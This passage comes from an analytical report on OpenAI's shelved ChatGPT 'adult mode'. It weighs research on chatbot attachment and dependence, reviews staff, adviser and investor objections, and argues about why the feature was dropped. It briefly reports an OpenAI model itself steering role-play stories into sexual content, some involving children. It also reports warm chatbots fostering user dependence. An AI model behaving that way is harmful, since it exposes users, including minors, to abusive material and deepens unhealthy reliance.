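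Still, the reports of the meeting give the members' conclusions but not the evidence behind them. The eight members also heard the same briefing in the same meeting, so they did not form eight independent judgments. Their warning was an informed forecast about a product nobody had used yet.

By June 2026, OpenAI's page listed six council members and no longer listed Andrew Przybylski of Oxford or Sara Johansen of Stanford. A Dr Sara Johansen, probably the same person, heads mental health and well-being product policy at OpenAI. There is no sign that either departure was related to adult mode.

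### Staff concerns, and which of them were Beiermeister's

Some OpenAI employees worried about compulsive use, about users drifting towards increasingly extreme material, and about the chatbot displacing friends and partners, according to The Decoder. An OpenAI spokeswoman said that ChatGPT would encourage users to seek relationships in the real world, Tangermann reported. That might help with displacement, though it seems at odds with the chatbot's role as the user's lover.

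The reports attribute none of these worries to Beiermeister by name. She reportedly worried about "certain users," who may or may not have included people at risk of dependence. The council made the argument about unhealthy dependence, and one unnamed member made the "suicide coach" remark. OpenAI fired Beiermeister in early January, so she may have left before the council met.

Her better-documented objections, which concern teenagers and child-exploitation content, would therefore be just as strong if the research below showed that erotic conversation is harmless for adults. Evidence that it harms them would be a further reason to oppose the launch, and perhaps one she had in mind.

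### The steps from erotica to harm

The council's warning needs several things to be true:

1. Explicit conversation makes users more attached to a chatbot than equally warm conversation without the sex. (The evidence is indirect, mostly forum posts and users' own accounts.)
2. Some attached users come to depend on the chatbot. (Experiments support a mild version of this for friendly chatbots, but they did not test sexual ones.)
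3. Dependence makes their lives worse, for instance by crowding out other people. (The evidence is mostly correlational.)
4. Lonely or mentally ill users suffer most, in rare cases fatally. (This rests on correlations and individual cases.)
5. Adult mode would have added to the harm, instead of attracting people who would otherwise have used a companion app. (This is untested, since OpenAI never released it.)

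Researchers also disagree about what to measure. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* notes that there is no official diagnosis of addiction to social chatbots, so researchers borrow scales from work on gaming or social media, or write their own. Some of these scales may confuse emotional dependence with practical dependence, according to *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*. For example, someone might panic during a ChatGPT outage only because they need it to meet a deadline the next day.

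### What the experiments found

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known early trial, run by researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. They asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

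People who talked longer each day finished the month lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot, and socialised less. The differences were small, with regression coefficients for daily use of 0.03 for loneliness (on a scale from 1 to 4) and 0.10 for emotional dependence (on a scale from 1 to 5). Although the study was an experiment, the researchers did not assign anyone to long or short use, so these results are correlations. Chatting may have made people lonelier, or people who were becoming lonelier may have chatted more.

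In the randomised comparisons, adjusted for time spent, people assigned to personal topics scored 0.06 lower on dependence than those who chose their own, although they were slightly lonelier. People who used the expressive voice scored 0.11 lower than those who used text, but the advantage of voice faded among heavy users. The adjustment makes these comparisons somewhat harder to interpret, because the assigned condition itself affected how long people talked. Text conversations also contained the most emotional content. OpenAI had good reasons for limiting adult mode to text, but this trial gives no reason to think that text protects users from attachment.

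The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT made people lonelier overall. Fang and colleagues acknowledge this omission, and *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) also criticises it. OpenAI's usual safeguards were in force, so the trial tested conversation with a chatbot that was supposed to decline erotica.

Some people at OpenAI reportedly thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. Hill and Valentino-DeVries wrote in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that the researchers had the idea of nudging people in very long sessions to take a break. OpenAI did not act on the idea until months later, after reports of severe effects on some users.

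*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial alongside an automated analysis of more than 3 million real conversations and a survey with 4,076 responses. Most people used ChatGPT in fairly neutral or practical ways, and a small number accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. The average user is therefore a poor guide to the council's worry, because adult mode could have harmed a few hundred thousand people without changing the average.

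The strongest experiment on attachment came later in 2025, in Kirk, Davidson and colleagues' *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They altered the internal activations of an open model, Llama 3.1, to make it warmer or colder in small steps. The warm versions joked, claimed feelings and experiences, and expressed interest in building a relationship. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation.

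The warm versions made people more attached. On scales from 0 to 100, their users scored about 6 points higher than users of the cold versions on both sadness when conversations ended and wanting AI companionship in future. But the warm versions' lead in how engaging people found them shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 by the twentieth.

Kirk and colleagues looked for people who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern they treat as a warning sign of dependence. About 23 percent of participants showed it. There was about one extra case for every 23 people given a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, or for every 11 when the conversations were also emotional. The pattern was found in questionnaire answers over a month, and it falls far short of an addiction that continues despite the loss of a job or a marriage.

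A month of chatbot warmth also had no measurable effect on mental health. The estimated effect on emotional health was zero, with a 95 percent confidence interval of plus or minus 0.05 standard deviations, so a large average effect over that period is very unlikely. But people who discussed emotional topics finished slightly worse off than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations.

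None of this research tested sexual content, and one result makes extrapolating to it risky. Attachment peaked with moderately warm versions of the chatbot and fell with the warmest, which apparently put people off. If sexual content works like added warmth, it might put off as many users as it draws in. But Kirk and colleagues recruited ordinary adults and gave them a chatbot they had not asked for, whereas adult mode would have gone to people who wanted that intensity.

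Altman's October post promised both erotica and a more human-like personality, and the experiment bears more directly on the personality. OpenAI held back the erotica but went ahead with the personality change. Customers can now choose a "friendly" or "quirky" ChatGPT, according to a New York Times passage in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. There is better evidence linking dependence to friendliness than to erotica.

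A smaller trial points the other way. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a 21-day study in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships, and four weeks after the study the word games had proved more habit-forming. This gives some reason to doubt that companions are inherently addictive. But with about 90 people in each group, a simple comparison could easily miss an effect smaller than 0.4 standard deviations, and the effects Kirk and colleagues found for mental health were all far smaller than that.

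### What is known about sexual and romantic use

The closest thing to evidence on erotica itself comes from Replika, a companion app whose maker removed erotic role-play. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* reviews a qualitative study in which users on a Reddit forum responded to the removal with grief, anger and a sense of loss. The reviewers compare this reaction to withdrawal and suggest that sexual bonding had intensified users' attachment.

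Erotic role-play may have deepened Replika users' attachment, but their distress at losing it doesn't establish how much of the attachment came from it. People also grieved when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a model that was not supposed to write erotica for them, so users can evidently form strong attachments without explicit sex. People who post on a forum about a lost companion are also likely to be the ones who minded most.

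Users' accounts of chatbot addiction suggest how sex might contribute. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) describes people who became hooked because the chatbot made them feel wanted, or because it would produce exactly the scenario they had in mind, including ones they were afraid to mention to anyone else. These accounts lend some support to the staff worry about compulsive use. They also make a drift towards extreme material plausible, though users who can ask for anything won't necessarily ask for more extreme material over time. The researchers treated sexual use as one use that can become compulsive, not as a separate type of addiction.

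*The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters. People who said they used it mainly for companionship reported lower well-being (coefficient −0.48, 95 percent confidence interval −0.70 to −0.25). The link was stronger among those who used the chatbots intensively or confided in them a lot. Heavier use overall was associated with higher well-being, so time spent with a chatbot is probably a poor measure of trouble.

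Romantic role-play was also common among survey participants who did not think of the chatbot as a partner. Romantic or intimate role-play appeared in 68 percent of the 4,664 chat sessions that 237 participants shared, but only 12 percent of all participants described their relationship with a chatbot in romantic terms. The two groups are not identical, and one person can supply many sessions, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that many users treat the romance as fiction. Adult mode would have served these users too, and they do not seem to be the people the council was worried about.

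Two studies from 2026 describe the others:

- In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a user who had been discussing a real relationship with a chatbot asked to date the chatbot instead. The same person was sad about confiding in an AI because "it feels like I have no one else". Emotional dependence appeared alongside relational harm 25 times in the chats that the researchers coded.
- *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses 185 reports of harm, including second-hand accounts, and records whether the user was romantically attached to the chatbot.

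Such work shows that dependence happens and what it is like, but not how often it happens, because researchers who collect reports of harm hear mainly from people with harm to report. It also can't show how the same people would have fared without the chatbot.

### Lonely people, satisfied users and ordinary erotica

Much of the correlation between companion chatbot use and unhappiness could exist because unhappy people are more likely to use these chatbots. Zhang and colleagues found that people with smaller social networks were more likely to seek companionship from chatbots. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) cites earlier research that found loneliness, isolation and dissatisfaction with human relationships to be among the main reasons people start romances with AI.

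Self-selection can produce a strong correlation even if chatbots do no harm. Suppose a fifth of adults are lonely, and lonely adults are three times as likely as others to take up a chatbot partner. Then 43 percent of people with chatbot partners would be lonely even if the chatbots had no effect on loneliness. But self-selection probably doesn't explain the whole correlation. The scoping review on mental-health harms cites a meta-analysis of 21 papers that found links between chatbot use and loneliness in both directions.

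Some lonely people may be better off with a chatbot. In a large study of Japanese adults, those who used AI companions reported higher well-being, most clearly if they were very lonely, according to *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*. Like the negative findings, this is a correlation and warrants the same caution, but it shows that companion use isn't always associated with lower well-being.

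The same person can both benefit from a chatbot and depend on it. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites research that identified a group of "satisfied dependents", who were less lonely than other users but scored higher on problematic use. Whether they are victims depends partly on how one understands dependence. People rely on spouses, dogs and churches, and few people consider that harmful unless something else goes wrong. But a company owns a user's chatbot partner and can change or withdraw it overnight, as Replika's users discovered.

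A defender of adult mode could add that adults have always read erotica, mostly without incident. They were also already getting it from AI. Fortune (2025) cited an Ark Invest estimate that adult AI platforms had taken 14.5 percent of a market the subscription site OnlyFans used to dominate, up from 1.5 percent a year earlier. Someone who moved from an obscure companion app to ChatGPT might have been safer, because OpenAI tries to detect distress.

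The comparison with books fits users who want a story better than those who want a lover. The defence that people would have switched from other apps does not apply to those who had never looked for a chatbot partner and would have found one in a product they used for work. In the study by Kirk and colleagues, a third of the British adults had turned to AI for companionship or emotional support in the past year, and most of them had used a general chatbot such as ChatGPT. Only 5 percent had used a companion app.

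The council was probably right that some adults would have become dependent on a sexual ChatGPT, since some already depend on the ordinary one. Sexual conversation could plausibly have made dependence more common or more severe, but this is still unsettled, as the evidence for it consists largely of forum posts and self-reports.

### Adler's demand for proof

Steven Adler, who led product safety at OpenAI in 2021, had seen a similar problem in a text role-playing game that a customer ran on OpenAI's models. The game's stories kept turning sexual. Sometimes the player steered them that way, and sometimes the model did. By one analysis, more than 30 percent of players' conversations were explicitly lewd, and some involved children or violent abduction. After months of debate, OpenAI banned erotic uses of its models, according to *Moral hazard*, DT Next's reprint of Adler's New York Times essay.

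Adler worried about how intensely some users bonded with chatbots, and he thought volatile sexual exchanges were risky for people who were already struggling. He did not object to erotica as such. His account is first-hand, but it concerns a much older model, and it shows that the attachment and the sexual exchanges occurred together, not that one caused the other.

In the essay, published two weeks after Altman's post, he questioned Altman's claim that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental-health problems. If the company had good reason to think it was ready for erotica, "it should show its work", he wrote, in a passage Tangermann quotes in *Former OpenAI Insider Says It’s Failed Its Users*. He suggested regular, perhaps quarterly, public reports on mental-health risks, like those YouTube, Meta and Reddit publish on other kinds of harm.

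That same week, OpenAI had released estimates that about 0.07 percent of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15 percent had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With more than 800 million weekly users, that meant at least 560,000 and 1.2 million people, respectively. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported that the company's 3 October update, made with the help of more than 170 mental-health experts, had cut unsatisfactory responses by 65 to 80 percent. According to Deepfake Watch, the improvement covered conversations about emotional reliance as well as psychosis and suicide.

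Adler called the figures a great first step but said OpenAI gave no earlier figures to show whether users were doing better. Georgetown Law (2025) added that the company had not explained its method in detail or committed to regular updates. The 65 to 80 percent reduction also applies to ChatGPT's replies, not the number of dependent users.

OpenAI's claim had some outside support. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that the MIT lab behind the earlier trial found a newer model much better in simulated mental-health crises. But the model still did poorly when users described feeling addicted to chatbots, the weakness that matters most for adult mode.

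OpenAI's closest thing to an answer on erotica is its statement, reproduced by Slashdot, that it would ask its new expert council how erotica might affect users' well-being. That was a reasonable plan, but by the time the council gave a unanimous warning in January, OpenAI had already told the members that it would proceed.

### A study that could settle it

A good study would begin with adults who had asked for adult mode and verified their age. Since all of them would want erotica, differences between the groups could not come from lonely people choosing it more often. Researchers would then randomly give each person one of these versions of ChatGPT for at least six months:

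- a warm, companionable chatbot that declines explicit content
- the same chatbot with explicit content allowed
- a chatbot that writes explicit stories but will not act as the user's lover

Comparing the two companionable versions would isolate the effect of sexual content. Comparing the two explicit versions would show whether dependence comes from the erotica itself or from a chatbot acting as a partner, and so whether OpenAI could safely offer erotic fiction alone.

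The researchers should measure dependence, loneliness and time with other people before, during and after the study, and check the answers against usage logs. The logs would also show whether requests became more extreme over time, as staff feared. The researchers would need about 1,600 people in each of the three groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between any two. OpenAI could quickly recruit the total of 4,800.

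Such a trial could not test the "suicide coach" warning. If 1 in 1,000 users had a severe crisis with the ordinary chatbot and 2 in 1,000 did with the erotic one, the researchers would need roughly 23,500 people in each group to have the same chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to exclude people in acute distress, the people the warning was about. For rare harms, OpenAI would need a slow, staged release with outside monitoring and a stopping rule fixed in advance.

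The Next Web reported that when OpenAI shelved the feature, it promised "long-term research on the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachments" before deciding on a product. OpenAI is right to study this, and to do so before deciding. But its statement did not include a commitment to random assignment, a sample size, independent researchers or publication. If OpenAI only follows people who already seek out explicit chats, it will probably find that many of them are lonely, but it still won't know whether the chats affected their loneliness.

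## Why OpenAI delayed and then shelved adult mode

OpenAI missed two launch dates for adult mode between December 2025 and March 2026. Its explanation changed along the way, and the need for long-term research was the last of several reasons it gave.

### The missed dates

Altman had promised erotica for December 2025. That month he sent staff a "code red" memo urging them to prioritize the core ChatGPT experience through the first quarter of 2026, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI Pushes Back ‘Adult Mode’ Rollout*, which relayed a TechCrunch report. Simo now expected adult mode to launch that same quarter, even though Altman had asked employees to focus on something else. She had also said that age prediction needed to improve before the launch, so even the first delay had both a business reason and a safety reason.

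OpenAI kept working on the feature. It rolled out age prediction in January, and in February Android Authority found evidence of a "Naughty chats" option in development.

In early March OpenAI dropped adult mode's first-quarter launch date without setting a new one. A spokesperson told the journalist Alex Heath that the delay was to "focus on work that is a higher priority for more users right now". Engadget's *OpenAI is reportedly pushing back the launch of its 'adult mode'* lists that work as better intelligence, personality and personalisation, and a more proactive ChatGPT. OpenAI also said it still believed in treating adults like adults, but that "getting the experience right will take more time", as quoted in TechRadar's *ChatGPT has delayed the roll out of its adult mode again*.

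The first half of the statement suggests that OpenAI was too busy to release the feature, and the second half suggests that the feature wasn't finished. Android Authority took the first meaning and wrote that the team did not seem to be running into roadblocks. By the middle of the month, however, OpenAI had added that internal concerns and technical challenges also played a role in the delay, The Decoder reported.

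In mid-March, OpenAI was still saying that adult mode was coming. Its spokesperson told the Wall Street Journal what the feature would and would not produce, and Tangermann, citing the Journal, wrote that the company aimed to launch in about a month. Outlook Business, summarising the same report, said only that OpenAI was still exploring the feature for the future. The one-month target may have been an internal hope, since OpenAI's public statement gave no date.

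Less than two weeks later OpenAI shelved the feature indefinitely. Engadget had written in mid-March that the company had pushed it back "a handful of times", but OpenAI had announced only two launch dates, December and the first quarter.

### When OpenAI shelved it

The best available date for the shelving of adult mode is Thursday 26 March 2026. OpenAI published no announcement but confirmed the decision to the Financial Times, and other outlets give different dates for that report.

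The Next Web dates the report to Wednesday (25 March). The Star's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026), a story from the news agency AFP, says the company spoke on Thursday. A copy of the AFP story published in the Philippines, *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026), is stamped 4:08 am on 27 March. If that is Manila time, it was early Thursday afternoon in San Francisco.

The Next Web also dates the closure of Sora, OpenAI's video app, to Monday of that week, while Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) and Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* both say Tuesday. The Next Web seems to have dated both events a day early. Alternatively, the Financial Times could have published late on Wednesday American time, when it was already Thursday in London. In either case, the news became public on 26 March, and OpenAI may have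 decided some days earlier.

### What OpenAI said

OpenAI said it wanted long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding on a product. It said there was not yet enough "empirical evidence", Engadget reported. According to the same article, OpenAI also wanted to focus on productivity tools such as coding assistants and drop "side quests".

The lack of evidence was real, but it doesn't explain the timing. The evidence was no better in October 2025, when Altman announced the feature, or in mid-March, when OpenAI said it was still coming. Something else must have made this lack matter more to the company, or made it more convenient to mention.

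### Staff and advisers

The Financial Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that some staff questioned whether a sexual chatbot fitted OpenAI's mission of making AI that benefits humanity. Business Today's (2026) summary of the report says that employees and investors worried about emotional dependence and about exposing minors to explicit material. It adds that people inside the company had already debated whether to scrap the feature by the time OpenAI announced the earlier delay.

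One former senior employee told the newspaper that the issue contributed to their departure. "AI shouldn't replace your friends or your family; you should have human connections," the person said. This is unusually direct evidence that OpenAI lost someone besides Beiermeister over the dispute, though the person is anonymous and, if "contributed" is accurate, had at least one other reason to leave. Engadget says simply that the employee left over the issue.

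The Expert Council unanimously opposed adult mode in January. OpenAI kept developing it for about two more months, so the council's warning alone did not stop the project. The warning may still have helped the staff and investors who objected later make their case.

### Investors

Some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside", two people told the Financial Times. The Next Web wrote that this may have been the decisive objection. heise online's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode* says investors' criticism and internal resistance were reportedly decisive together. Other summaries of the Financial Times report list the objections without ranking them, so "decisive" may be the outlets' word and not the newspaper's.

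The investors' reasoning is easy to follow with rough numbers. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* put OpenAI's valuation at $730 billion, so a scandal that took one percent off it would have cost shareholders $7.3 billion. One percent more paying consumers would have brought in $120 million a year. If investors valued each extra dollar of annual revenue at a generous $25, that gain would have been worth $3 billion, less than half the loss. The launch could still have been worthwhile if a scandal was unlikely, but in early 2026 few investors would have assumed that.

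The recent Grok scandal, which continued even after a safety patch, had "spooked" investors, Axios reported. OpenAI also faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, and in the week it shelved adult mode, it listed them among the top risks to its business in a financial document for investors, according to The Next Web. The US Federal Trade Commission was also investigating how chatbots from OpenAI and other companies could harm children and teenagers.

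All this was more pressing because OpenAI was preparing for a stock-market listing as early as the fourth quarter of 2026, according to Business Today. Gus Hurwitz, a technology-law scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, told Axios that it was a bad time to frighten potential investors with "legal, regulatory, or political uncertainty".

### Technical trouble

OpenAI had not solved either of the engineering problems that adult mode depended on: keeping illegal scenarios out of its models' explicit writing, and telling minors from adults.

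Reports on the shelving disagree about whether every adult would also have had to prove their age. The Next Web says OpenAI relied on age prediction instead of hard identity checks. But The Decoder reports that ChatGPT's app code referred to the feature as "Citron Mode", with age verification planned for users aged 18 and over. This is some evidence that OpenAI meant to check everyone, though the company might have counted a confident prediction as verification.

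### The retreat from side projects

In the week before the closures, Simo told employees that OpenAI was "orienting aggressively" towards highly productive uses and pausing all "side quests" to concentrate on coding and business customers, according to a CNBC report cited by Axios. Simo had defended adult mode on a podcast the month before. It is unclear from the report whether she called adult mode a side quest.

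On 24 March OpenAI announced that it would close Sora and stop handling purchases inside ChatGPT. Closing Sora also ended a planned $1 billion investment by Disney. TechSpot wrote that OpenAI was reportedly building a "super app" that combined ChatGPT with its web browser and coding agent, and that it planned to double its workforce to about 8,000.

Shelving adult mode fits this retreat less well than closing Sora does. Generating video takes a lot of computing power, so closing Sora freed resources that OpenAI wanted for other products. Adult mode would have produced only text, and an explicit conversation needs about as much computing power as any other conversation of the same length. Shelving it would have freed some engineers and policy staff, but the main benefit was probably lower legal and reputational risk.

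### Did safety or business decide it?

If OpenAI shelved adult mode because of the safety objections, it would likely have done so when those objections were strongest or when new evidence of danger appeared. It would also likely have been willing to give up a profitable feature, and have said what would make the feature safe enough. If OpenAI shelved it for business reasons, it would likely have done so when its strategy changed, and have ended other consumer projects at the same time, including some that posed no comparable danger to users.

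The timing suggests that OpenAI shelved adult mode for business reasons more than safety reasons. OpenAI carried on after the council's unanimous warning, and it still promised the feature in mid-March, after the Journal had reported the age-prediction errors and the trouble with blocking abuse content. No account describes a new safety finding in the following days, but OpenAI's strategy did change. In the same week, it scaled back in-chat shopping, which had no comparable child-safety problem. Hurwitz told Axios he would look at the erotica decision first as "simply a pure business decision", like the one to close Sora.

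OpenAI also never said what would make adult mode acceptable. It promised research, but did not specify how low the age check's error rate had to be or what findings on attachment would allow a launch.

Still, commercial reasons alone do not explain why adult mode had not already launched. Safety problems seem to have delayed it until the business case for it had collapsed. Altman had promised it for December, and if the age checks and the model had worked by then, OpenAI would probably have launched it months before the retreat began. Withdrawing a feature that people already use is much harder than dropping an unreleased one.

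The investors' objection was partly about safety, because they feared a scandal and weak safeguards made one more likely. Jessica Ji, the Georgetown University analyst, told Axios that public pressure over child safety and mental health had grown continuously since Altman's announcement. If that pressure persuaded investors, critics of the feature influenced OpenAI through them, whether or not they convinced any executive that the feature was wrong.

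The most likely explanation is that OpenAI shelved adult mode in March because of its business priorities, and that unresolved safety problems caused much of the delay and a good part of the commercial risk. Stronger safeguards alone might not have saved adult mode in late March, because the expected profit would still have been small. OpenAI might have kept going if it had expected a much larger profit, since it had already continued despite its advisers' warning. This last judgment is less certain, because nobody outside the company knows whether executives would have approved a launch with the existing safeguards.

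The two explanations also lead to different predictions. If safety was the main concern, OpenAI would likely revive adult mode once it had reassuring research and a better age check, even if the feature would earn little. If business was the main concern, OpenAI could keep it shelved whatever the research finds, or revive it without waiting for the research if a rival starts making serious money from erotica.

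### Did Beiermeister influence the outcome?

There is no direct evidence that Beiermeister's objections contributed to the shelving. TechSpot's report on the decision mentions her only as an earlier opponent of the feature. The former senior employee who spoke to the Financial Times is probably someone else, since Engadget refers to the employee as "he" and the employee chose to leave OpenAI, whereas Beiermeister was fired.

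Her objections did not stop the project while she was there, and OpenAI worked on adult mode for more than two months after she had gone. Other people could also see the problems she reportedly raised. The council warned about minors, engineers saw the forbidden scenes, and investors could read about Grok in the news. OpenAI would probably have shelved adult mode in March even if she had never objected.

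Beiermeister could have influenced the outcome indirectly. As head of product policy, she may have set launch requirements that her team kept applying, which would have slowed the work and helped push the launch past the first quarter. Colleagues who heard her doubts may have repeated them in the later debate over scrapping the feature. The Journal's February report on her dismissal also made the internal dispute public about six weeks before OpenAI shelved the feature, and investors dislike publicity about a fired safety critic. If that publicity contributed to the decision, her dismissal would have influenced the outcome more than her arguments did.

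All of these routes are plausible, but no account of the decision describes any of them. Launch requirements her team drafted in late 2025, or messages in which executives or investors cited her, would be much better evidence of her influence than the resemblance between her reported worries and the problems OpenAI later had.

### Where adult mode stands in late 2026

On 6 September 2026, the Brazilian newspaper Crítica reported in *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) that OpenAI had not cancelled adult mode or set a launch date, and that ChatGPT still restricted requests for erotica. The headline, which says that ChatGPT is considering the option, makes the project sound more active than the article does. A regional newspaper is a weak source for OpenAI's plans, but this account is consistent with OpenAI's own statement in August that it filters graphic erotic content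 for users in general.

OpenAI published an updated Model Spec on 24 March, the day it announced Sora's closure. Axios noted that the company now described its mission in terms of health, science, education and work, with nothing resembling entertainment. Axios did not report any change to the rule against erotica, and ChatGPT's restrictions in August and September suggest that the ban remained in force. The rule's wording is not a reliable sign of OpenAI's intentions, because the company can lift the ban for adults without changing the wording.

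OpenAI's newer releases have been about protection. In August, Bonifacic (2026) reported in *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today* that the company had begun releasing the new version for teenagers. In November, OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced guidance for developers and support for police investigators, alongside the image classifier and user warnings. OpenAI would need better protections like these to revive adult mode, but a company facing lawsuits over teenagers' deaths would need them anyway, so these releases are not a sign that erotica is coming back.

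Simo no longer runs OpenAI's products, so any new attempt to launch adult mode would need a different executive in charge. Bloomberg's *OpenAI COO Shifts Out of Role, AGI CEO Taking Medical Leave* (2026) reported a reshuffle of senior executives on 3 April, eight days after the shelving. The "AGI CEO" in the headline was almost certainly Simo, who left her post in July after a medical leave and stayed on as an adviser. The reports do not connect her leave with adult mode.
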